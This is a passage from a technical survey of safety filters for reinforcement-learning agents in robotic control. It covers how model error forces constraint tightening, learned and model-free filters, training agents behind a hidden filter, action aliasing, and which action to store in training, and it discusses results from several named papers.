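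Choosing $2h$ over the faster $10h$ left some room for errors, but only those that grow with speed. The vehicle could travel up to five times as far in each step as the model predicts without crossing the limit. A smaller coefficient is worse against a constant drift, however, because it makes the filter push back less strongly. With $u \le h$, the vehicle would settle half a metre beyond the limit, compared with only five centimetres with $u \le 10h$.

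Finding $W$ is difficult because the error depends on how the agent drives the system. Engineers who measure the error during calm operation may get a bound that fails once an exploring agent makes abrupt movements.

### Worst-case tightening

The simplest remedy is to assume the worst error at every step. The vehicle's filter then requires $h - 0.1u - 0.05 \ge 0.8h$, which gives

$$u \le \frac{0.2h - 0.05}{0.1} = 2h - 0.5 .$$

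With drift, the margin again shrinks by a fifth per step and never reaches zero. Without drift, the margin follows $h' = 0.8h + 0.05$ and settles at 0.25 metres. The vehicle then can't get any closer to the limit, even if its task is to park 0.1 metres from it.

Both outcomes follow from one formula. If the filter assumes a drift of $b$ metres per step and the actual drift is $d$, the vehicle comes to rest at a margin of

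$$\frac{b - d}{0.2} .$$

Overestimating $b$ reduces performance, while underestimating it reduces safety, and the rule multiplies either error by five. Since a collision is usually worse than some lost space, engineers tend to choose a large $b$. A filter designed for the strongest wind then keeps the vehicle just as far from the limit on a still day.

Tightening can also mislead an agent that treats the filter's corrections as evidence of danger. If the vehicle stands ten centimetres from the limit and there is no drift, the tightened filter makes it back away, and the agent would wrongly learn that standing still there is unsafe.

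Model error can restrict a predictive filter much more, because the filter has to allow for errors along the whole plan. If the drift can be up to 0.05 metres per step in either direction, the vehicle's position after 20 steps is uncertain by a metre each way. A filter that requires every possible position to be safe would find no 20-step plan ending in a gap less than two metres wide. Robust planners reduce this uncertainty by including a feedback rule in the plan, which steers the vehicle back whenever it strays from the planned path. If the feedback halves the deviation at each step before the new error arrives, the deviation never exceeds 0.1 metres, however long the plan. The region around the planned path that contains all possible positions is called a tube. To keep the tube narrow, the planner must reserve some steering and braking for the feedback, which leaves less for the plan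 itself.

### Learning the error from data

Measurements can recover much of the lost performance. If data show that the drift is always between 0 and 0.02 metres per step, the filter needs to tighten its rule by only 0.02 metres. The vehicle can then always get within ten centimetres of the limit.

The earlier method for learning such errors is Gaussian process regression, which fits a function to the measured errors. For any state and action, it gives a best estimate of the error and an uncertainty that grows with distance from the data. The filter adds the estimate to its model and tightens its constraints by a multiple of the uncertainty. It therefore tightens them less where the system has often been, and the tightening shrinks as data accumulate. But the guarantee usually holds only with high probability, and only if the assumptions about how smoothly the error varies are right.

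Standard Gaussian processes have trouble with large datasets because the computation grows with the cube of the number of data points, so ten times as much data takes about a thousand times as long to fit. Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, give this as a reason to use neural networks, which can model complicated systems from a great deal of data. But a neural network also makes predictions for states it has no data about, and these may be badly wrong. A predictive filter makes this worse because it searches for a plan that satisfies the constraints. If the model wrongly predicts that a dangerous manoeuvre is harmless, the search may well find that manoeuvre, a problem researchers call model exploitation.

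The filter that Frauenknecht and colleagues propose, UPSi, restricts its plans to states and actions where the model is reliable. It uses an ensemble of five small networks trained on the same data. Each network predicts the next state and the amount of random noise in it. The predicted noise, $\bar\Sigma$, comes from the system itself, and more data won't remove it. The disagreement between the five predictions, $\hat\Sigma$, indicates a lack of data. UPSi compares the two with

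$$G = \bar\Sigma\,(\bar\Sigma + \hat\Sigma)^{-1}$$

and allows a state and action into a plan only if the average of $G$ over the state variables is at least a threshold $\xi$. The average is close to 1 when the networks agree and close to 0 when their disagreement dwarfs the noise. For a single state variable and $\xi = 0.9$, the disagreement may be at most a third of the noise, both measured as standard deviations. The test is relative, so it tolerates more disagreement in a noisy system than in a precise one.

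Inside this region, UPSi surrounds each plan with a tube of ellipsoids that accounts for the noise and for the error from linearising the networks. Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that the tube contains every state the real system could reach if the noise is bounded and the dynamics are smooth enough. They also assume that wherever $G$ is high enough, the model has no significant bias and doesn't underestimate the noise. UPSi therefore replaces the bound on model error with an assumption that the five networks are right when they agree. As a check, they simulated 100,000 trajectories of a cart balancing a pole, and the tube contained them all. The model in that test was trained on 30,000 trajectories, and the test used constants that would often be unknown in practice.

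The training experiments used a simpler version of the filter. Its tube calculation left out the linearisation error and the feedback, and its plan could violate constraints at a high penalty. Frauenknecht and colleagues acknowledge that these changes break the formal guarantees. They compared this version with XMPSC, an earlier filter that also uses a neural ensemble but has no certainty test, over eight training runs on each of three simulated systems.

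| | Pendulum | Cart and pole | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variables | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| Training steps with no feasible plan, UPSi | 11 (0.04%) | 382 (0.75%) | 430 (0.42%) |
| Training steps with no feasible plan, XMPSC | 142 (0.56%) | 3,660 (7.15%) | 664 (0.65%) |
| Share of evaluation steps corrected, UPSi | 10.9–52.3% | 46.4–95.8% | 80.9–100% |
| Share of evaluation steps corrected, XMPSC | 0–49.9% | 0–79.9% | 0–38.6% |
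| Time per optimisation in training, UPSi | 0.04–0.10 s | 0.27–1.68 s | 10.0–25.8 s |

UPSi also led to fewer constraint violations than XMPSC, especially on the two larger systems, and the agents performed about as well as agents without a filter. So the certainty test seems useful even without the theorem. Frauenknecht and colleagues suggest that it matters more in larger state spaces, which offer more room for model exploitation. The drone results only partly support this, because UPSi's advantage in finding feasible plans was much smaller there than on the other systems. The drone's tube was also quite thin, scaled to contain only 40 per cent of the predicted distribution. The filter took ten seconds or more per decision, which is far too slow to fly a real drone.

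### Correcting the gap to the full system

A reduced-order model's errors are more predictable than those of a model with unknown drift, because they come from parts of the system that engineers left out on purpose. Engineers often have a detailed simulator that includes those parts.

The vehicle's model assumes, for instance, that the speed changes as soon as the filter commands it. Suppose the real vehicle takes a quarter of a second to close about two thirds of the gap between its speed and the command. If it starts two metres from the limit at 4 m/s and the filter continuously applies $u \le 2h$, the margin $h$ after $t$ seconds is $2e^{-2t}\cos 2t$. The vehicle crosses the limit after about 0.8 seconds and overshoots by 13 centimetres. A constant buffer, $u \le 2h - 0.3$, would prevent this, but the vehicle would come to rest 15 centimetres short of the limit, even though the buffer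 is no longer needed once the speed matches the command.

Earlier guarantees for reduced models required this kind of tracking error to die out completely, which never happens on real hardware. In *Learning for Layered Safety-Critical Control with Predictive Control Barrier Functions*, Compton, Cohen and Ames instead add a buffer that depends on the full state $x$, so that the reduced model with state $z$ and commanded velocity $v$ must satisfy

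$$\dot h(z, v) \ge -\alpha h(z) + \delta(x) .$$

The buffer $\delta(x)$ is the smallest one with which the full system, starting from $x$, satisfies a barrier condition at all later times. By construction, a filter with this buffer keeps the full system safe.

They also prove that such a buffer exists, because a large enough constant would do. If the tracking controller reduces its error fast enough but leaves a persistent error of size $\mu$, a constant buffer is sufficient for suitable starting states when

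$$\delta_0 \ge \frac{C_h\,\mu}{\alpha_x\,\rho} ,$$

where $C_h$ bounds how strongly the command affects $h$, $\rho$ converts between two measures of the tracking error, and $\alpha_x$ is the rate in the full system's barrier condition. The required buffer is proportional to the tracking error, just as the vehicle's stand-off distance was proportional to the assumed drift. The state-dependent $\delta(x)$ is never larger than this constant and can be zero where the tracking is good.

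To compute $\delta$, the filter starts at zero and simulates the full system a short way ahead. It finds the worst violation of the barrier condition, raises $\delta$ in proportion, and simulates again. This is slow, so Compton and colleagues also train a neural network to predict $\delta$ from a large number of parallel simulations. The training penalises underestimates more heavily than overestimates, because only underestimates are dangerous. It also randomly varies the robot's centre of mass, whose exact position is uncertain and strongly affects the real robot's behaviour.

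The robot, ARCHER, hops on one leg and steers by spinning three flywheels. Its full state includes position, orientation, velocities and flywheel speeds, but the filter models it as a point moving in a plane. Compton and colleagues had it cross a cluttered area with three versions of the filter. The standard barrier filter violated the safety constraint several times. Both versions with a predictive buffer stayed safe throughout, though the one that simulated online could update its buffer only about five times a second, compared with a hundred for the one that used a network. The faster version also accounted for the robot's inability to change its velocity in mid-air, which the point model leaves out. Its buffer rose during each flight and dropped when the foot touched the ground and the velocity could be corrected.

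With only one crossing per filter, the experiment is more a demonstration than a statistical test. The theorem also doesn't apply to the version that ran on the robot, because the simulations covered only a limited time ahead and the network only approximates their results. Still, the approach lets engineers replace a proof about the tracking controller with a simulator whose errors they can vary and test. It also means that a filter built on a crude model can contain detailed information about the real system. An agent with access to ARCHER's point model would learn little about hopping, but it would learn from the buffer when the robot can still change course.

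### Filters learned without an explicit model

A filter can avoid errors from a wrong model by not using a model. If it scores pairs of states and actions, instead of states alone, it doesn't have to predict where an action leads. This is similar to what a critic does for reward, and researchers have used critic training methods to train such filters.

In *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (2024), Sue, Choudhary and colleagues train a second agent alongside the one that learns the task. This safety agent earns up to 1 per step for keeping its distance from failure and receives a penalty when it fails. A fixed penalty would not be enough, because discounting weakens it. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a penalty of 100 for a crash 200 steps ahead counts for only about 13, while the rewards collected on the way can add up to 87, so a state bound to fail could look safe. Their penalty instead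 grows with time at the rate needed to cancel the discounting, so it always outweighs the rewards. A state then has a positive value if the agent can stay safe from there and a negative value if it is bound to fail. The filter allows an action if its value is above zero, and otherwise executes the action with the highest value.

Sue and colleagues prove that this filter always keeps the system in the safe set if the scores are exact, but acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't hold for learned scores. They recommend raising the threshold above zero to make the filter more cautious, and report that this maintained safety in tests that included simulated vehicles and a real soft robotic limb. Raising the threshold is another form of tightening, but engineers set the threshold by trial, without a formula for how high it needs to be.

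He, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints*, recover such a formula. Their filter permits an action if a learned function $Q^B(s,a)$ is at most zero. In one of their methods, the function is trained on the behaviour of an expert controller, one that engineers already trust to be safe from some set of starting states. If the learned function violates the conditions for safety by no more than $\varepsilon$, the system satisfies its original constraints provided that training tightens them by

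$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\beta},$$

where $\beta$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the safety value must improve under the expert. The filter must also relax its own test to $Q^B \le \varepsilon(1+\beta)/(1-\beta)$, because a learned function might otherwise reject every action in some states.

For a simulated car among obstacles, He et al. used $\beta = 0.1$ and measured $\varepsilon = 0.083$, which requires tightening the constraints by 0.18, and they used 0.2. With $\beta = 0.9$, the same error would require 1.66, and no state would satisfy the constraints because the car's permitted speeds only range from 0 to 1. He et al. checked $\varepsilon$ only at the training samples, so their guarantee for all other states is statistical. A version trained by reinforcement learning needs no expert and found a larger safe set, but they exclude it from the theorem because its learning error may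 have no bound.

As before, the guarantee holds as long as the error stays within a bound, but the error is now in the safety scores rather than in a model of the dynamics. These filters cannot ensure safety while they are learning. He and colleagues concede that collecting the training data will inevitably violate constraints unless it is done in a simulator, and a simulator has its own errors.

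*Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) falls between the two approaches. Its filter solves a quadratic program like the one in a conventional predictive filter, but reinforcement learning sets the constraints that a model would normally supply. Because the filter's structure is simple, a computer can check after training whether it will keep a linear system safe starting from any state in a chosen set. This check requires a model of the system's dynamics, even though training does not.

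In one experiment by Yin and colleagues, a cart balancing a pole had to follow a wave-shaped reference that reached the safety limit at its peaks, while noise disturbed the proposed actions. At one noise level, the unfiltered controller violated the constraints in 23 per cent of steps. Adding a conventional predictive filter with a linearised model raised this to 68 per cent, while the learned filter had no violations. Yin and colleagues attribute the failure to the conventional filter's short planning horizon, which let the system drift into states it could not recover from. Their other results also suggest that model error is not the only cause. The same kind of filter ran out of feasible plans on a double integrator (a point whose acceleration the agent controls), for which its linear model was exact. A filter with an exact model, a feasible start and a proper terminal set should not run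 out of feasible plans. The comparison may therefore be better evidence about how this particular baseline was built than about models in general.

A filter without a model could give an agent a safety score for each action the agent considers, but no predictions of the next state to train on.

### Whether training pushes the agent towards the boundary

Errors in the simplified model matter more when the agent operates close to a constraint. An error of five centimetres is irrelevant in the middle of an empty room. In theory, agents should often end up near a constraint, because when the most rewarding behaviour would break one, the best permitted behaviour often lies right at the limit. For example, the fastest line through a corner touches the edge of the track. Projection adds to the problem because its corrected actions have no slack, so even a small error in the wrong direction violates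 the condition.

There is little direct evidence that reward optimisation has this effect. Several of the experiments described so far put the system at the boundary by design. The drones in the multi-step filter study followed a path that led outside the permitted region, and Yin and colleagues' reference touched the limit at every peak. These tests show how filters perform at the boundary, but in none of them did a reward function lead the system there.

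The correction rates for UPSi are weaker evidence than they first appear, even though the agents learned from reward and the filter changed most of the drone's actions. The drone only had to climb to a height of one metre, and its constraints were on tilt. The cart's target was also well inside its track, so neither goal required the agent to go near a limit. With XMPSC, some runs on each of the same tasks needed no corrections. The high rates for UPSi may therefore reflect its certainty test, which also rejects actions that are merely unfamiliar, and many of the corrections may have been tiny. A racing task would be a much better test, because seeking reward would push the agent towards the constraints. Researchers would need to record how close the agent comes to the limit and how large the model's error is there, because an average over the whole flight could hide both.

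## Training with the filter hidden inside the environment

The simplest way to train an agent behind a safety filter is to give it no information about the filter. To the agent, the vehicle two metres from its limit then seems physically unable to go faster than 4 m/s. In theory, the agent can still learn to perform as well as any safe agent, provided the filter is perfect.

### The filtered environment and its optimum

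Let $P(\cdot \mid s,a)$ be the probabilities of the next state when the system executes action $a$ in state $s$. The filtered environment puts the filter in front of both the dynamics and the reward:

$$P_\phi(\cdot \mid s,a) = P(\cdot \mid s, \phi(s,a)), \qquad r_\phi(s,a) = r(s, \phi(s,a)) .$$

The filtered environment's states are those in $\Omega^*$, the largest control-invariant set without failures, and the agent can propose any action, safe or not. If the filter $\phi$ is a fixed function of the state and the proposed action, the filtered environment is still an ordinary Markov decision process, and any standard algorithm can train in it.

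Oh and colleagues prove their theorem for a perfect filter, whose output always lies in the safe action set $\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)$ and which leaves actions already in that set unchanged. They also assume that training episodes start inside $\Omega^*$, rewards are bounded, and the dynamics and the filter do not change over time. Under these assumptions, the system never leaves $\Omega^*$, whatever actions the agent proposes during training. An algorithm that converges on ordinary decision processes of this kind also converges on the filtered one. If a policy's return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible in the filtered environment, then the return of the same policy, run through the same filter, is within $\varepsilon$ of the best return that any safe policy can achieve on the original system.

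The safety claim follows from the definition of the filter, and the convergence claim from the fact that the filtered environment has fixed dynamics and bounded rewards. Optimality takes a little more work. The best return $V(s)$ in the filtered environment satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits it into the next reward and the best return from the next state:

$$V(s) = \sup_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \Big\{ r(s,\phi(s,a)) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P(\cdot \mid s,\phi(s,a))}\big[V(s')\big] \Big\} .$$

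The proposal $a$ enters only through $\phi(s,a)$. As $a$ runs over all actions, $\phi(s,a)$ runs over exactly $\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)$. It takes no value outside that set, because the filter's output is always safe, and it misses no value inside, because the filter leaves safe actions alone. The equation is therefore the same as

$$V(s) = \sup_{\tilde a \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)} \Big\{ r(s,\tilde a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P(\cdot \mid s,\tilde a)}\big[V(s')\big] \Big\} ,$$

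which describes an agent that knows the safe action set and chooses only from it. Since $\gamma$ is below 1, the equation has a single bounded solution, so the two agents have the same best return in every state. A policy that proposes $a$ and has $\phi(s,a)$ executed also earns exactly what a policy proposing $\phi(s,a)$ directly would earn, which carries the result over from values to policies.

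Oh and colleagues show that choosing only from $\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}$ doesn't rule out any safe policy. From any state outside $\Omega^*$, every policy has some chance of eventually failing, so a policy that might ever leave $\Omega^*$ isn't guaranteed to be safe.

### The Safety Gymnasium experiments

Oh and colleagues tested the approach in Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks for comparing safe learning algorithms. They used a small car with two driven wheels. In the Goal task, the car must reach a fixed point inside a square wall without touching any of four pillars. In the Circle task, it must drive along a circle as fast as it can without crossing the wall around it. The car observes 72 numbers in the Goal task and 40 in the Circle task, far too many to compute a safe set on a grid.

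They therefore trained their filters in the simulator as well. They used reinforcement learning to produce a fallback policy, trained only to keep its distance from walls and pillars, and a value function that estimates the margin this policy can maintain. One version of the filter overrides any proposed action that looks unsafe according to the value function. The other, the rollout filter, works like model predictive shielding. It passes a proposed action if the fallback policy then brings the car almost to a standstill within 100 simulated steps.

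The task policies were trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), a common algorithm that learns a stochastic policy. The baselines were SAC without a filter, where a violation ended the episode, and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which limits the expected cost of violations. Each method had five training runs, which lasted 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle.

The rollout filter allowed no violations in any run of either task. The value-based filter allowed some, though fewer than either baseline. On Goal, the filtered agents ended with about the same return as unfiltered SAC. On Circle, agents trained with the rollout filter learned faster than all the others and reached a clearly higher return. CPO's return was much lower after the same number of steps. With longer training, CPO caught up on Goal but only matched unfiltered SAC on Circle.

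These results support the method, but they test the theorem only loosely. The reported count of zero covers only training on the task. The fallback policy had already trained in the simulator for two million steps, 13 to 20 times as long as the task policies, and presumably crashed many times. The rollout filter also appears to predict with the same simulator that runs the task, so there is no model mismatch. The theorem compares a filtered agent with the best safe policy, whose return in these tasks is unknown. Unfiltered SAC's return is not a substitute, because a safe agent scored higher than unfiltered SAC on Circle. The comparison with CPO is also uneven, because CPO's networks had 64 units per layer and SAC's had 256.

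### Filters that the theorem does not cover

Oh and colleagues acknowledge that an overly restrictive filter may keep the agent from performing well. Their proof also suggests how much performance the agent loses, although they don't draw this conclusion. For any fixed filter, $\phi(s,a)$ is always an action the filter can output, so the agent trains towards the best policy that uses only those actions. For example, a vehicle whose filter keeps it 25 centimetres from the limit will learn the best way to drive with that margin. Revealing the filter to the agent wouldn't make a better policy possible, since the same actions would be available, so the loss comes from the filter's caution and not from hiding it.

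Oh and colleagues also assume that the filter never changes. Judging from how they work, several of the filters described earlier seem to break this assumption. Wabersich and Zeilinger's pendulum filter updated its model after every episode, so an action it corrected in one episode could pass in the next. To the agent, this is a change in the physics of the environment. If the updates eventually stop, the theorem applies from then on, but the agent may still be learning from data recorded under the old filter. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' multi-step filter predicts what the policy will propose next, so every policy update also changes the environment in which the policy trains.

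Predictive filters can also depend on the past, because they fall back on a stored plan when they find no new one. The vehicle could then execute different actions for the same state and proposed action, depending on the stored plan. Including that plan in the state would solve this in theory, but an agent trained with a hidden filter can't observe it. The practical harm depends on how often planning fails. For the neural-network filter UPSi, planning failed in under one per cent of training steps.

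The theorem also guarantees optimality only in the limit, so it would hold even if the filter made an agent need a thousand times as many trials. Oh and colleagues leave the rate of convergence to later work. Their convergence result also requires that the algorithm's usual conditions, such as enough exploration, hold in the filtered environment. They attribute the speed-up on Circle to the filter preventing crashes that would otherwise cut episodes short, since driving fast around the circle brings an exploring car close to the wall. On Goal, the direct route is often clear anyway, so the filter had fewer crashes to prevent.

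### Action aliasing and the flat critic

A filter can also slow learning. When the vehicle is two metres from the limit, its filter changes proposals of 5, 6 and 9 m/s to 4 m/s. All three proposals lead to the same next margin, 1.6 metres, and the same reward, so the agent cannot learn from them that 5 m/s was closer to acceptable than 9 m/s.

Markgraf and colleagues describe exactly which proposals this action aliasing merges. Let $u^b$ be a point on the boundary of a convex safe action set. A direction $n$ points straight out of the set at $u^b$ if

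$$n^\top (u - u^b) \le 0 \quad \text{for every safe action } u .$$

These directions form the normal cone at $u^b$. Their lemma states that projection sends every unsafe proposal of the form $u^e = u^b + \zeta n$, with $\zeta > 0$, to $u^b$. To see why, compare the distance from $u^e$ to any other safe action $u$:

$$\|u^e - u\|^2 = \|u^e - u^b\|^2 + \|u^b - u\|^2 + 2\zeta\, n^\top (u^b - u) .$$

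The definition of $n$ ensures that the last term is not negative, so no safe action is closer to $u^e$ than $u^b$ is. For the vehicle, the highest safe speed is 4 m/s, so the only outward direction is toward higher speeds, and the filter reduces all of them to 4 m/s.

When an action has more than one component, the filter can preserve some of the information in the agent's proposal. If a drone may approach a wall at no more than 4 m/s but can move sideways freely, its filter changes a proposal of 6 m/s forwards and 1 m/s sideways to 4 m/s forwards and 1 m/s sideways, so the agent can still learn which sideways speed is best. Where two constraints meet in a corner, the filter maps a whole wedge of proposals to a single point, and the agent learns nothing about either component from them.

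Aliasing matters because of what it does to the critic. Since all the merged proposals lead to the same future, a second lemma of Markgraf and colleagues concludes that they have the same value:

$$q_\pi(s, u^e) = q_\pi(s, u^b) .$$

The critic goes flat in the outward direction. Suppose the vehicle would do best at 3 m/s, and the return from speed $u$ is $-(u-3)^2$ because going faster wastes energy. The true critic of the filtered environment is then

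$$q(s,u) = \begin{cases} -(u-3)^2 & \text{if } u \le 4, \\ -1 & \text{if } u > 4. \end{cases}$$

For a deterministic policy that proposes 3.9 m/s, the slope is −1.8, so training lowers its speed. For one that proposes 6 m/s, the slope is zero, so training doesn't change the proposal and the vehicle keeps driving at 4 m/s. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Oh and colleagues, because the best policy in the filtered environment still earns as much as the best safe one, even though the gradient doesn't lead from 6 m/s to that policy. If the vehicle would do best at 4 m/s or more, the region of zero slope is harmless, because every proposal in it already gives the best safe speed.

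Training also gives stochastic policies no signal for choosing among the merged proposals, but these policies sometimes draw an action from outside the flat region. If the vehicle's policy draws speeds from a normal distribution with a mean of 6 m/s and a standard deviation of 1 m/s, about one proposal in 44 falls below 4 m/s, and the policy can learn from it that slower is better. With a mean of 9 m/s, that happens about once in 3.5 million proposals. How far a policy has strayed into the unsafe region can therefore greatly affect how quickly it learns to slow down, even though the filter makes all such policies behave almost identically.

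An override merges even more proposals because it replaces every rejected one, including its sideways component, with the same backup action. The value is therefore constant across the whole unsafe region and often jumps at its edge.

Markgraf and colleagues point out that the critic is completely flat only if it is perfect, and that errors in a learned critic may make the problem milder. A likely reason is that neural networks fit smooth curves. If the critic has learned that the value falls between 3 and 4 m/s, its estimate may keep falling for a while beyond 4 m/s, which gives a policy at 5 m/s a slope back towards the safe speeds. At 9 m/s, the slope could point either way. The agent would be relying on an error that more training data could remove.

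Errors in a learned critic don't always help training. Markgraf and colleagues trained a network to predict the values of random actions for a quadrotor in one fixed state, then updated a deterministic policy for 50 steps along the network's gradient. Without a filter, the policy reached the best action, which was safe. With the filter in the environment, it stopped outside the safe action set, and projecting its proposal onto that set would not have given the best safe action. However, their full training runs in filtered environments showed no convergence problems. A common remedy for aliasing is to subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the size of the filter's correction, which makes proposing 9 m/s worse than proposing 5 m/s.

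### Which action to store

Krasowski and colleagues suggest that whether to store the proposed or the executed action should depend on the algorithm. They recommend storing the proposed action for on-policy algorithms, which update the policy only with data that the current policy has just collected. Storing the executed action may work better for off-policy algorithms, which reuse old data, typically from a large replay buffer. Both recommendations are tentative, but a derivation supports the first.

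Wang, Jing and colleagues (2024), in *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning*, write out the probability of a whole filtered trajectory $\tau$:

$$\Pr_\theta(\tau) = \Pr(s_0) \prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\; G(\tilde a_t \mid s_t, a_t)\; P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, \tilde a_t) .$$

Here $G$ is the filter, which may be random. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only the terms with $\pi_\theta$ depend on the policy's parameters. The filter and the dynamics drop out when one differentiates, which leaves

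$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[ R(\tau) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \Big] ,$$

where $R(\tau)$ is the total reward. This is the ordinary policy gradient with the proposed action in it, and an algorithm can compute it without any information about the filter. The derivation requires that the filter doesn't depend on $\theta$. Wang and colleagues therefore specify that, if their filter judges safety by what some nominal policy would do next, that policy must not be the one in training. The multi-step filter seems to fail this condition.

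Using the executed action in this formula gives wrong results. Suppose the policy with a mean of 6 m/s and a standard deviation of 1 earns a return of 1 at every speed, so there is nothing to learn. For a speed $a$, the derivative of $\log \pi$ with respect to the mean is $a - 6$. The proposed speeds average 6, so updates computed from them average to zero, as they should. The executed speeds average just under 4, so updates computed from them lower the mean by about 2 times the learning rate on average. If every return were −1, the same mistake would push the policy further into the unsafe region. Most algorithms subtract an average from the returns, which removes the error in this example but not in general.

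Off-policy algorithms with a critic can use either action as long as they are consistent. Their critics learn from the reward plus the estimated value of the next action. A critic of the filtered environment stores the proposal and uses the policy's next proposal:

$$q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\, q(s', \pi(s')) .$$

A critic of the original system stores the executed action, and Markgraf and colleagues note that it must then filter the next action too:

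$$q(s,\tilde a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\, q\big(s', \phi(s', \pi(s'))\big) .$$

Training a critic on executed actions and then using it to evaluate unfiltered proposals causes problems. At two metres from the limit, the vehicle never executes more than 4 m/s, so the critic has no data about 9 m/s there. If the algorithm then evaluates an unfiltered proposal of 9 m/s, the critic's estimate is a guess, which the algorithm uses in the next update.

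Storing the executed action instead of the proposed one has two advantages for off-policy learning. If the filter reduces proposals of 5, 6 and 9 m/s to 4 m/s, the agent gets three measurements of what happens at 4 m/s. The records also describe the system without the filter, so they remain valid if engineers change the filter. A record that a proposal of 9 m/s led to a margin of 1.6 metres, by contrast, becomes false as soon as the filter allows a higher speed. But the algorithm must be able to see the executed action and to call the filter when it computes the next value. An agent behind an opaque filter can do neither, so it has to store its proposals.

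Krasowski and colleagues compared action replacement, projection and masking on two tasks, balancing an inverted pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. Replacement includes both overrides by a backup controller and filters that substitute a random safe action. All the methods kept both systems safe. Replacement, the simplest method, performed best on average across five learning algorithms. Adding a penalty for triggering the filter improved training further.

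Replacement surprisingly beat projection, even though it discards more of the proposal. Exploration may partly explain this. Krasowski and colleagues observe that projection makes the system execute boundary actions disproportionately often, while replacement with random safe actions spreads the agent's experience over the whole safe set. Both tasks also reward staying close to a balanced position that is safe, so an agent gives up little reward by backing away from the boundary. The ranking might differ in a race, where the best actions lie on the boundary.

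### Training through a learned filter

*FAITH* trains a task policy in a filtered environment where the filter is a neural network that is still learning. A safety critic estimates the worst violation that will follow from an action. The filter network learns to change each proposed action as little as possible while keeping that estimate below zero. The task policy trains on-policy with PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm, and uses the probabilities of its own proposals, as the derivation above requires. The filter stays fixed during each policy update but changes between updates. The paper applies the theorem of Oh and colleagues to a perfect filter and states that the learned filter has no such guarantee.

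One of its experiments is especially informative because the best possible controller is known. A point with limited acceleration has to stay between −1 and 1, but the reward is highest at −2 and 2, so pursuing reward constantly pushes the point towards the limit. The other task is a version of the Circle task with the car. The table gives the average return (higher is better) and, among episodes that could have stayed safe, the share that had no violation.

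| Set-up | Point: return | Point: safe | Car: return | Car: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible controller | −219.4 | 100% | – | – |
| PPO trained through an exact barrier filter | −219.4 | 100% | – | – |
| FAITH | −220.6 | 100% | 19.2 | 100% |
| FAITH, policy not trained through the filter | −230.5 | 97.5% | 9.0 | 98.4% |
| New PPO policy trained through FAITH's finished filter | −221.1 | 99.98% | 18.5 | 100% |
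| PPO trained through a simplified-model filter, cautious | −241.4 | 99.95% | – | – |
| PPO trained through a simplified-model filter, permissive | −187.5 | 0% | – | – |

With an exact filter, the agent came within 0.03 of the best possible return. This experiment is closer to a direct test of the theorem than the Safety Gymnasium ones, although the system has only two state variables. With the learned filter, the agent came within 1.3. When the policy didn't train through the filter, the shortfall grew to 11.1, and on the car task the return fell by more than half. An agent can evidently adapt to a filter that nobody has described to it, and adapting raised the return considerably on these tasks.

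The simplified-model filter assumed that the point could change its velocity instantly. With a cautious setting, it was nearly always safe but gave a poor return. With a permissive setting, the agent left the permitted region in every episode and so earned more than any safe controller could. This provides some of the direct evidence that the earlier experiments lacked, because here the reward led the agent to where the model was wrong. FAITH's own filter was vulnerable in the same way. When its weight on safety was a quarter of the normal maximum, only 0.01 per cent of the point's episodes stayed safe.

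*FAITH* also trained a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints to walk without entering protected areas. The robot stayed out of them in 99.95 per cent of 4,096 trials and kept 97 per cent of the unfiltered policy's return. A barrier filter with a reduced-order model, attached to a policy that had never trained with it, was safe in 99.71 per cent of trials, with practically the same return. Training through the filter seems to matter much less on an easy task like this one, where the unfiltered policy was already safe four times out of five. The results for the point and the car come from three training runs per method, using whichever of three late checkpoints was safest in separate validation trials. For the physical robot, the paper reports only demonstrations, without statistics.

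### Reasons to keep the filter hidden

Convenience is a strong argument for hiding the filter inside the environment. The learning algorithm is unchanged, so it keeps any theoretical guarantees it has, as Markgraf and colleagues note. Engineers can train an existing implementation behind the filter without differentiating through an optimisation problem at every update. Wang and colleagues point out that their filter, in turn, uses only the value of the proposed action, so the policy can be a neural network that the filter treats as a black box.

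The filter can also serve more than one task. Oh and colleagues stress that engineers have to compute it only once for any number of task policies, as long as the dynamics and the definition of failure stay the same. One team can then verify the filter while others train policies for delivery, inspection or racing. FAITH offers some support, since new policies trained through its finished filter did about as well as the originals. But the new policies learned the same tasks as the originals, so the result doesn't show that a filter can serve a new task.

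Hiding the filter also keeps safety out of the agent's objective, so the agent pursues reward alone. If one policy has to both earn reward and avoid harm, the updates for these aims can conflict, and engineers have to decide how to weight them. *FAITH* gives this separation as the main reason for its design.

The policy and the filter are not fully separate, because the policy comes to depend on the filter during training. Under the rule $u \le 2h$, the filter limits the vehicle to 4 m/s when it is two metres from the limit. The agent may have settled on proposing 9 m/s there, since that had the same effect as proposing 4. If engineers later improve the model and replace the rule with the more permissive $u \le 10h$, the new filter allows up to 20 m/s at that distance. It passes the 9 m/s proposal unchanged, and the vehicle drives at more than twice the speed it ever reached there in training.

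## Penalising corrections, and running the policy without its filter

An agent that proposes 9 m/s where its filter allows 4 has no incentive to propose less, because the excess doesn't reduce its reward. The simplest remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter changes a proposal. This doesn't require changing the training algorithm or giving the agent access to the filter's rule or model.

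### Putting a price on corrections

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues write the penalised reward in a general form,

$$r_\lambda(s,a) = r(s,\tilde a) - \lambda\, p(a,\tilde a) ,$$

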